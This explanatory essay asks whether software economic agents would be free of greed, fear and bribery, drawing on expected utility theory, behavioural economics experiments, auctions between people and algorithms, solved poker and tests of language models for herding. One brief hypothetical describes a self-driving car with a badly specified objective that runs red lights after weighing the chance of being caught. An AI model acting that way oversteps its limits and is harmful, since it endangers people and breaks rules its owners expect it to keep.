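# Would programmed economic agents be free of greed, fear and bribery?

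## What does it mean to say that a programmed agent is free of greed, fear and bribes?

Homo economicus, or economic man, is a model of a person who has consistent preferences and always picks the best available action. Economists built a century of theory on it, and experiments have since shown that real people depart from it in many ways. Since the 1990s, some economists and computer scientists have suggested that software might fit the model better. A program has no moods, and it pursues whatever objective its designer gave it. A stronger and more popular version of the idea is that programmed agents, meaning any software that makes economic choices on someone's behalf, would feel neither greed nor fear and could not be bribed.

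"Rational" has a narrower meaning in this argument than in ordinary speech, and the claim looks rather different once that meaning is clear.

### Expected utility

When the results of an action are uncertain, picking the best action means picking the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act *A* as

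$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *O* is the set of possible outcomes, *P<sub>A</sub>(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U(o)* is the utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers that outcome. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, staying dry without it has a utility of 10, and getting wet has a utility of 0.

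| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. A second walker, who minds the rain less, ranks the three outcomes in the same order but scores them 4 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands. For this walker, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second walker should leave it. Neither walker is making a mistake. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to settle a risky choice, and the scores must also reflect how much worse one outcome is than another.

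The model does require consistent preferences. They must be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries. The philosopher Hausman gives the usual argument for transitivity in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Suppose a man prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and starts out owning z. He should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and another to swap x for z. He then owns z again but has lost the three fees. Economists call such a person a money pump.

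The model requires little of an agent's preferences beyond consistency. In Hausman's example, Peter can prefer a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots without being irrational, provided he does not also prefer being healthy to being unhealthy. Utility only marks where an option stands in someone's ranking and cannot be accumulated, so "maximising utility" does not mean grabbing as much as possible.

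Self-interest is therefore a separate assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners can maximise expected utility, and so can a parent who would die to save a child. *Rational != Self-interested* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, distinguishes rationality, which concerns means, from self-interest, which concerns ends. Giving thousands of dollars to a charity that the evaluator GiveWell recommends is rational and unselfish, whereas day trading on tips from dubious websites while commission fees use up one's savings is selfish and irrational. Economists often add self-interest anyway because it keeps their models simple, and the phrase "homo economicus" tends to suggest it. The model by itself doesn't imply that software is either selfish or incorruptible, though someone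 who hears that software resembles homo economicus may picture it as one or the other.

### Who makes the claim

The economist Varian (1995) made an early version of this claim in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*. He accepted the common complaint that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, takes a "hyper-rational" view of people, but suggested that hyper-rationality might suit software agents, since they presumably compute much better than humans.

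In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that software might end up rational whatever its starting design. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving in circles. Animals can keep such flaws for a long time, because evolution corrects only those that reduce the number of offspring in situations that occur. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to find and remove its flaws in advance, and once it has none left, it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro therefore predicted that classical economic theory will describe AIs much better than it describes people. His argument applies only to systems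 that redesign themselves. A trading program that runs the same code year after year keeps whatever inconsistencies its programmers left in it.

The name machina economicus comes from a 2015 article in *Science* by the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman. They wrote that AI researchers "aim to construct a synthetic homo economicus" (quoted in Naudé's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*). In an accompanying interview, Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes said that perfect rationality is out of reach in many complex real-world settings and will almost surely remain so. His example of a success was narrow. After decades of work, researchers had effectively solved a restricted, two-player version of one form of poker. He also thought machina economicus might need its own economic theories. Naudé, an economist, similarly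 thinks AI systems may resemble homo economicus more closely than people do, but that their computing power is finite too.

Marwala (2015), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Theory*, extended the claim from single agents to whole markets. An efficient market is one whose prices already reflect the relevant information, so traders find it hard to beat. Marwala argued that real markets fall short because traders are imperfect and their information is incomplete, and that markets therefore become more efficient as AI traders join them. He gave no data, and his argument leaves out a condition: better traders produce better prices only if their remaining mistakes are not all in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss the related case of AI agents that shop for people. Prices still reflect what people want if markets are large and the agents'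 mistakes average out to zero and are independent of one another. Agents that are copies of one program do not meet this condition, because their mistakes are not independent.

Marwala and Hurwitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories*, name greed and fear among the traits that humans inherited because they brought an evolutionary advantage. They ask whether machines could decide by rational choice theory instead of loss aversion, though they present this more as a question than a finding. They are optimistic mainly because they expect machines to be more consistent than people, who change their minds for all sorts of irrelevant reasons when they face the same decision at different times. Bribery became part of the discussion when Albania's government gave an AI "minister" responsibility for public tenders in 2025.

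In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, the economist Hanson (2008) responded to a criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's forecasts were full of opaque agents, "little black boxes" much like humans but cheaper to make. He thought the important part was what happens when someone opens the boxes and redesigns the minds inside. Hanson found it odd to hear that economic models assume too much humanity, since people usually complain that they assume too little. Unless they have reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, risk-neutral, selfish and immortal, know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, then, economists cannot tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. Hanson allowed that better models could include some differences, such as an AI's ability to copy itself,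 or to prove that it means what it says by revealing its own workings.

Yudkowsky thought that an economy of genuinely selfish humans would collapse, or at least have to spend vastly more on policing. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate, and that the extra policing would be modest.

Hanson's reply is a good defence of simple models, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine fits the model. A model that describes people and programs in the same way is no evidence about which of them is greedier. To find that out, somebody has to look at how the program works, as Yudkowsky asked.

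### Three kinds of programmed agent

An explicit maximiser is a programmed agent whose code contains a stated objective and a procedure for finding the action that scores highest on it, so anyone who can read the code can see the agent's objective. Omohundro's example is a chess program whose utility function is the total number of games it wins. The program stores its beliefs, as probabilities, separately from its preferences.

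A learning agent finds its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward that a designer writes. Naudé counts reward functions among AI's equivalents of utility functions. But the reward is part of the training program, which produces a rule for acting that scored well in the situations the agent met during training. Nobody wrote that rule or checked it against every situation the agent will meet later.

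A language-model agent has no objective written in its code. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in human text. They then adjust it, for example by rewarding answers that human raters are likely to prefer or that fit a list of written principles, and the user gives it a task in words. Hadfield and Koh treat today's agents as optimisers but conclude that we cannot be sure what they are optimising. One of Naudé's reasons for applying economic theory to AI is weaker for these agents. He suggests that some human violations of expected utility need not worry AI designers because their agents are not human, but a model that learned from human writing is less clearly separate from the people who wrote it.

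### Preference and error

Ordinary talk of greed, fear and bribery mixes preferences with errors. A preference is what an agent wants, and an error is a mistake in belief or reasoning that the agent makes in pursuing it. Hausman uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to show that choices do not simply reveal preferences. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, although he could still have run away with her. He preferred eloping to death, but he chose death because he falsely believed that Juliet was dead.

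Greed can mean wanting more, or it can mean overreaching. A day trader who loses his savings to commission fees overreaches, because he ends up with less money than he started with. A company that patiently maximises profit wants more, but may be making no mistake. Software can be greedy in the sense of wanting more, because a programmer need only write profit into its objective. Omohundro illustrates this with two rational agents that reason in the same way but have different goals. One seeks wealth and devotes its resources to earning money, while the other is altruistic and spends its resources on trying to create world peace.

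Fear can mean a dislike of risk or panic. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Suppose utility is the square root of wealth. A man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9 if he keeps his money. If he buys the ticket, he has an even chance of 141.4 or 0, which averages 70.7, so he refuses. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 without the ticket and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 with it, so he buys. A program with this utility function would always turn the ticket down on the poorer man's behalf, without feeling anything. Someone who panics might instead sell a share at a price that is too low by their own estimates.

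In the case of bribes, the distinction counts against the popular claim. An official who cares only about money and is neutral about risk will accept a 10,000-euro bribe that carries a one-in-ten chance of a 50,000-euro fine, because the expected fine is 5,000 euros and he comes out 5,000 euros ahead on average. A selfish homo economicus takes every profitable bribe, and better reasoning only makes him better at identifying them. If a programmed agent refuses a bribe, the reason must be that its objective gives no value to what the briber offers. Such an agent could still favour the wrong bidder by mistake if somebody deceived it with a forged certificate.

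Taking emotion out of a decision-maker could therefore remove some errors and leave preferences as they were. Studies of people with damage to the amygdala, a brain structure central to processing emotion, partly support this. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* describes an experiment in which such patients had no loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, but still wanted money and responded normally to the size of a reward. However, researchers dispute how far loss aversion depends on emotion, because some brain-imaging studies found it without any special role for the amygdala. It is also debatable whether loss aversion is always an error, since a person may simply mind losses more.

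The framing effect is a clearer case of error. People choose differently when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains, even though nothing they care about has changed. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two patients whose amygdalae had degenerated completely. Both still showed the effect, and they were more willing to gamble than the healthy comparison group. At least in people, then, losing emotion may leave a bias in place and change their willingness to take risks. The study tested only two patients, however, and the researchers caution that the disease may do more than destroy the amygdala.

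Software can also make costly errors unrelated to emotion. Varian describes a selling agent programmed to accept any offer above the lowest price its owner will take. A buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the agent accepts, paying barely more than the minimum.

An agent with a poor strategy needs information and computation to find a better one. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. Because of these limits, any machine will make some errors. A machine may also have a misspecified objective, which is a stated goal that differs from what its owner wants. In that case, an agent can reason flawlessly and still pursue the wrong goal. Parkes's example, in the Harvard SEAS interview, is a self-driving car told only to reach the city as quickly as possible. It might run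 red lights after weighing the time saved against the probability of getting caught, the same calculation the corrupt official made.

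## How do people depart from the economist's model?

Anyone who claims that software would choose better than people needs to explain how people choose. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two questions about choosing between gambles, and many people's answers to them are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Economists have collected and disputed such cases ever since.

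### The Allais paradox

*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in dollars. A participant chooses between A, a certain $1 million, and B, which pays $1 million with a probability of 89%, $5 million with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The participant then chooses between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people pick A and D. They pick A because B carries a 1% risk of getting nothing when they could have had $1 million for certain. They pick D because a win is unlikely either way and 10% feels much like 11%, so they go for the larger prize.

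Let *u* be the utility of a prize in millions of dollars. Preferring A to B means

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring D to C means

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides leaves the previous inequality with its sign reversed. No set of utilities satisfies both. A cautious person can choose A and C, and a bold one can choose B and D, but no degree of caution explains A together with D.

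The same point is easier to see with a hundred numbered lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to prefer either option in a pair. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The statistician Leonard Savage, who built much of the modern theory, chose A and D when Allais put a version of the problem to him. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described laying the choices out as tickets and then switching from D to C, as if correcting an error. Allais thought the original choices were not an error, because a reasonable person may value certainty for its own sake.

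The effect also appears with smaller sums. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure sum. When they divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 4,000. Economists call this the common ratio effect. Expected utility theory again rules it out, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number cannot change which option has the higher expected utility.

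Some of this pattern may reflect careless answering rather than real preference. Suppose a woman with consistent preferences slightly prefers the sure 3,000, but answers with some random error and so picks it 80% of the time. In the scaled-down pair, the gap in expected utility is a quarter of the size, but her errors are just as large. Under a common (logistic) model of such errors, she now picks the 3,000 only about 59% of the time. An experimenter who compares the two percentages would wrongly conclude that she had violated the theory.

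*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) proposes a stricter test. It counts the effect only if more than half the choices favour the safe option in one pair and more than half favour the risky option in the other. Random error of this sort cannot produce that pattern. An earlier survey had found evidence consistent with the effect in 78% of 143 experiments. On the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse.

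The effect also depends heavily on the numbers in the question. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments on Allais's original problem and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes. McGranaghan and colleagues gave 2,102 online participants problems with 20 different combinations of probabilities. They found the classic effects near the classic numbers, but across much of the remaining range the common ratio effect was modest and Allais's original pattern was strongly reversed.

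Expected utility still fails as a description of people, because an expected-utility maximiser would show neither the Allais pattern nor its reverse. These findings are a bigger problem for the theories that economists built to replace expected utility, most of which treat the Allais pattern as a general feature of human choice.

### Prospect theory

The best known of those theories is Kahneman and Tversky's own. Prospect theory is a description of what people do, and its inventors did not offer it as advice. People in the theory judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth it leaves them with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of gaining or losing *x* dollars as

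$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

They estimated α and β at 0.88 each, which means each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. They estimated λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, at 2.25, so a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

Consider a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. It earns $25 on average. The gain has a value of 150<sup>0.88</sup>, or about 82.2, and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 100<sup>0.88</sup>, or about −129.5. Weighting each by one half gives

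$$0.5 \times 82.2 - 0.5 \times 129.5 \approx -23.6$$

The total is negative, so the person in the theory turns the bet down. Ordinary risk aversion would rarely lead someone to refuse it. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth would refuse only if they owned less than about $156.

The full theory also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

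with γ estimated at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Using these weights changes the value of the coin toss only slightly, to about −24, but they matter a great deal near 0 and 1. Raising the chance of a gain from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009 to its weight, whereas raising it from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088, nearly ten times as much. This is the theory's explanation of the Allais choices, because the 1% risk in B spoils a certainty and the 1% difference between C and D does not. With the 1992 estimates and Allais's probabilities, the explanation works when the larger prize is only moderately bigger, such as $1.2 million against $1 million. It fails for $1 million and $5 million, where the larger prize is so attractive that the formula favours B.

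The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between gambles and sure sums. Their answers showed a pattern that looks like both greed and fear. For the median student, a 5% chance of winning $100 was worth $14, far more than its average payoff of $5, but a 95% chance was worth only $78. Losses reversed the pattern: a 5% chance of losing $100 felt as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance felt as bad as losing $84. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the full pattern across gains and losses. People like this buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The formula is only an approximation. It implies that people would want a possible gain of about $274 before risking $100 on a coin toss, but the median student wanted $202.

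A 25-person sample is small, but the results from the original 1979 questions have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put those questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were smaller, and 12 of the 13 comparisons that matter to the theory came out as before.

### How loss averse are people?

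The loss-aversion coefficient is less well established than the rest of the theory. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) summarises two other analyses that found much lower values. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and found 1.07 in lotteries whose gains and losses were equal in size and in no particular order, a figure statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion.

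For small sums, where value is roughly proportional to money, someone with a coefficient of 1.96 would need a possible gain of at least $196 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss. Someone with a coefficient of 1.31 would need $131, and someone with a coefficient of 1.07 would need $107.

Much of the disagreement about loss aversion concerns the questions that experimenters ask. If every bet on a list offers larger gains than losses, a participant who simply rejects the worse half will look loss averse, and one who likes risking losses has no way to show it. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, point to an earlier survey of the general population that offered 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average.

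They included such bets in their own surveys, which covered 3,000 people representative of the US population. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accept losing bets even after their general attitude to risk is taken into account. The simplest test was an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. In a representative sample of 1,000, 60% took it, compared with 28% of the undergraduates who answered a very similar survey. The researchers asked economists to predict these results, and they guessed 31% for the students but only 30% for the general population. A general love of gambling doesn't explain the difference, because only 39% of the same representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90.

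Loss-tolerant people also reported more recent gambling, a larger share of their assets in stocks and fewer financial assets overall. Colin Camerer worked on both this study and the meta-analysis that found a coefficient of 1.955, so the two results did not come from rival groups of researchers. Loss aversion is probably common among the students who take part in economics experiments and much less universal among other people. A typical human coefficient of 2 is therefore a poor benchmark for a machine.

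### Bubbles and day traders

Gambles on paper don't involve other people, while greed and fear in the popular sense usually involve a crowd. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, built a market in which all the traders knew the dividend odds and could work out what a share was worth. In one version, the share lasted 15 periods and paid a dividend after each, which was equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents. The average dividend was 24 cents, so a share was worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start and lost 24 cents every period until it was worth nothing.

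Prices should have stepped down steadily, but in 14 of the 22 experiments they rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Experience with earlier markets made bubbles less likely but did not eliminate them.

A trader who pays $5 for a share worth $3.60 may not be making a mistake, because she may expect to resell it for $6. In that case she is greedy only in the sense of wanting more. Lei, Noussair and Plott tested this explanation in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2001) by forbidding buyers to resell. Prices still rose above what the dividends could justify. Some buyers must have been making errors, since they could not resell, although boredom may have played a part because trading is the only thing to do in a laboratory market.

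Neither experiment measured what the traders felt. *Fear and Greed in Financial Markets* (Lo, Repin and Steenbarger, 2005) tried to measure this by having 80 day traders fill in daily surveys of their emotions for five weeks. The researchers compared the surveys with each trader's profits and losses. Traders who reacted more intensely to gains and losses had significantly worse results. The study also used a standard personality test, but found no personality type that traded better than others.

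The finding, which is popular with people who want emotion out of markets, is a correlation. Strong feelings may cause bad trades, but they may also result from them, particularly when traders are using their own money. All the participants had working emotions, so the study compared stronger reactions with milder ones and offers no evidence about a trader without emotions.

### Bribes and unfair offers

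Bribery is harder to classify than panic, because taking a bribe can be what the selfish version of the model predicts. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 2002) studied bribery in the laboratory. One player, acting as a firm, could send money to another, acting as a public official, who could accept or refuse it. The official then chose between two options. One was better for the firm, cost the official slightly more and, in the main version of the game, took money from the other participants in the room. The same two people played together for 30 rounds.

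If both players are selfish and reason perfectly, nobody pays a bribe. In round 30, the last, the official already has the firm's money and gains nothing by returning the favour, so he keeps the money and picks the cheaper option. The firm foresees this and sends nothing. Because nothing done in round 29 can change what happens in round 30, the same reasoning applies to round 29, and so on back to round 1. In the experiment, many pairs nevertheless built up steady exchanges of money for favours. The harm to other participants had no apparent effect on these pairs.

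An official who keeps an offered payment and ignores the damage to strangers is acting out of self-interest. The official departs from self-interest by returning the favour at a personal cost when no contract requires it. This may be partly calculation, since an official who repays the firm in round 5 can expect more money in round 6. But bribery works only if the firm trusts the official not to simply pocket the payment, and that trust is reasonable because people habitually repay kindness. A purely selfish official would be less useful to a briber who had to pay in advance.

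In another version, every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out of the experiment without pay. This significantly reduced bribery, as it would among selfish players. But participants tended to underestimate the risk of being thrown out, which is about 8.6% for a pair that takes the chance in all 30 rounds.

The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, involves the opposite impulse, a willingness to pay to punish. One player proposes how to split a sum such as $10. The other can accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept a single cent. In his survey *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), Camerer reported that responders reject offers below a fifth of the total about half the time.

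Rejecting $2 is expensive but not inconsistent. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote down a utility function in which a player who receives less than the other loses α points for every dollar of the gap. Accepting $2 while the proposer keeps $8 is then worth

$$2 - \alpha(8 - 2) = 2 - 6\alpha$$

which is less than zero whenever α is above one third. Rejection leaves both players with nothing and is worth exactly zero, so a responder who minds unfairness this much maximises utility by rejecting. Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that people rejected unfair offers more often when they thought a person had made them than when a computer had. Someone who had merely misunderstood the game would have no reason to distinguish the two. An engineer who removed this behaviour from an agent would be changing what the agent wants, and its owner might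 have preferred to keep it.

### Gigerenzer's objection

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of the supposed errors are not errors either. He said they look like errors because behavioural economists judge people by rules of logic that ignore the environment in which people learned to choose.

One of his examples concerns coin tosses. Many people think heads-heads-tails is more likely to turn up than heads-heads-heads, and they are right about short runs of more than three tosses. Of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads. Textbooks treat the belief as a fallacy because each pattern has a probability of one in eight in exactly three tosses, but people mostly see longer runs.

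Gigerenzer makes a similar point about the framing effect. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, is usually hinting that she recommends it. A patient who responds to her choice of words is using information that the number alone doesn't include. This defence is weaker when an experimenter picks the wording at random, because the wording then hints at nothing and the patient is still reacting as he would in ordinary conversation.

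His favourite example from finance is the rule of splitting money equally among the available investments. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of market data and found that none was consistently better. The sophisticated methods have to estimate average returns and how the investments move together, and errors in those estimates offset the gains from optimising. For a portfolio of 25 assets, the researchers calculated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of past data to beat the equal split. With less data than that, an investor who ignores most of it can do as well as one who uses all of it.

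The objection is weaker against mistakes people make when they are told the odds. The 60% of Americans who accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 did not have to estimate anything. Gigerenzer can reply that people seldom know the odds so exactly in everyday life, but casinos and scratch cards come close, and people who accepted losing bets in the survey were also more likely to gamble outside it.

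## Do programmed agents make better economic choices than people?

A fair comparison gives people and software the same task and scores them the same way. Auctions suit this well because an experimenter can set what each item is worth to each trader and then calculate the profits.

### Software traders against people

In a continuous double auction, buyers can announce a bid and sellers an asking price at any moment, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts. Most large stock and commodity exchanges work this way. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes the first such auctions between people and software, which researchers at IBM ran. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum price. If a buyer with a maximum of $1.50 paid $1.00 to a seller with a minimum of $0.20, the buyer earned 50 cents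 and the seller 80 cents.

The IBM team used two trading programs. One, adapted from a strategy by the economists Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, explicitly maximises expected profit. It uses recent bids and offers to estimate the probability that someone will accept each possible price, multiplies this by the profit at that price, and quotes the price with the highest result. Suppose a seller's limit is $1.00 and the program estimates an 80% chance of selling at $1.50, a 50% chance at $2.00 and a 20% chance at $2.50. The expected profits are 40, 50 and 30 cents, so the program quotes $2.00.

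The computer scientist Dave Cliff designed the other program, ZIP. It adds a profit margin to its limit price and follows a few simple rules to raise or lower the margin as the market moves, without the kind of calculation the first program does.

Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the UK government, summarises the six experiments. Each group's score is its profit as a percentage of what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. People averaged 87.6% and the programs 102.6%, and people did worse in every experiment. A group can score above 100% by trading at prices better for it than the equilibrium price, at the other group's expense. The result surprised Das and colleagues because groups made up only of people or only of programs had scored close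 to 100% in earlier work.

The maximiser averaged 102.3% and ZIP 103.0%, a difference too small to mean much in six experiments. ZIP's few rules of thumb did as well as the maximiser's calculation of expected profit, so that calculation is unlikely to be the reason the programs won.

Speed is a more likely reason. The IBM team slowed its programs down, but in five of the six experiments they still became active about once a second and whenever anyone made a new bid or offer. Foresight reports ten newer experiments in which six people and six programs traded for 20 minutes. Each trader received a new order roughly every 30 seconds, while in the older design all the orders arrived together at the start of a trading period. This time people captured 95% of the available profit and the programs 90%, a statistically significant difference.

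The programs usually traded within two seconds of receiving an order. People more often posted a price and waited for someone to meet it, which is profitable when orders arrive slowly. Some of the programs ran ZIP, which Cliff had designed, so the review he co-wrote reported a defeat for his own design. Others ran a newer strategy, Adaptive-Aggressive. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reported that this strategy had beaten its predecessors in the older kind of market. The experiments show that the IBM result depended on the kind of market, but they don't show that people would win in real markets, because the review warns that the timing of the orders may have favoured people.

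### Solved poker

A program can come very close to perfect play if the rules are fixed and it has enough computing time. The best example is the result Parkes mentioned for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) gives the game about 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible states and about 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> points at which a player has to decide without seeing the other player's cards. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same reduces the decision points to about 14 trillion.

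Their program played against itself. At every decision point it kept a running total for each action, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual play. If the regret is 30 chips for raising, 10 for calling and less than zero for folding, the program next raises with a probability of three quarters and calls with a probability of one quarter. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat in the long run. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for more than two months.

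The strategy is not quite perfect. An opponent who knew it completely and exploited every weakness would win about a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand, so if it were $10, the opponent would win about one cent per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, and luck could still hide an edge that small.

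An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the strongest opponent but does not adjust to exploit a weak one. The most profitable reply to someone who folds too often is to bluff more, but the solved strategy keeps bluffing at the same rate, so even in poker the program does not always choose the best action against its opponent. Poker's rules also list every card and every payoff, which is rare in economic life. An agent buying a used car, for example, has to estimate how likely the car is to break down.

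### A test of herding

Language-model agents have no objective in their code, so researchers test them much as they test people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether four models would herd, meaning follow other people's choices instead of their own information. They used an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

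1. A computer secretly sets the value of an asset at 0 or 100, with equal odds. Trading opens at a price of 50.
2. Each of eight traders says what they would do after a white signal and what they would do after a blue one. If the asset is worth 100, the signal is white 70% of the time. If it is worth 0, the signal is blue 70% of the time.
3. The computer picks one trader, shows that trader a signal and carries out the choice to buy, sell or do nothing.
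4. The others see the trade but not the signal, and the computer adjusts the price.
5. After eight rounds, with one turn for each trader, the computer reveals the value. A buyer earns the value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

In one version, every trader receives a signal and the computer sets the price accordingly. The first purchase suggests that the buyer saw white, so the price rises to 70. A second purchase raises it to about 84.5. If the third trader sees blue, the asset's expected value is

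$$100 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.845}{0.3 \times 0.845 + 0.7 \times 0.155} \approx 70$$

which is below the price, so this trader should sell. After a white signal the expected value would be about 93, and the trader should buy. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so the best policy is always to follow one's own signal. Hansen and Lee call a choice "rational" if it means buying on white and selling on blue.

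In the other version, there is only a 15% chance of news that changes the asset's value. Without news, the value stays at 50 and the trades are random. A trader who receives a signal can tell that there is news, but the computer doesn't have that information, so it treats most trades as noise and barely moves the price. The table gives the share of choices that were "rational" in this sense.

| | Every trader has a signal | News is rare |
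|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 46% | 51% |
| Average of the four models | 61% | 97% |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 | 71% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37% | 100% |

On average, the models did better than the professionals, but two of the four did worse when every trader had a signal. Many of the choices those two models got wrong were half right, such as buying on white but doing nothing on blue. None of the models bought on blue and sold on white, which the professionals did 3.4% of the time.

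The models' main mistake was to ignore the earlier trades. At a price of 15.52, one agent chose to buy even on a blue signal, because it valued the asset at 30. That valuation would have been correct in the opening round, but several traders had since sold, and with a blue signal the asset's expected value was only about 7.

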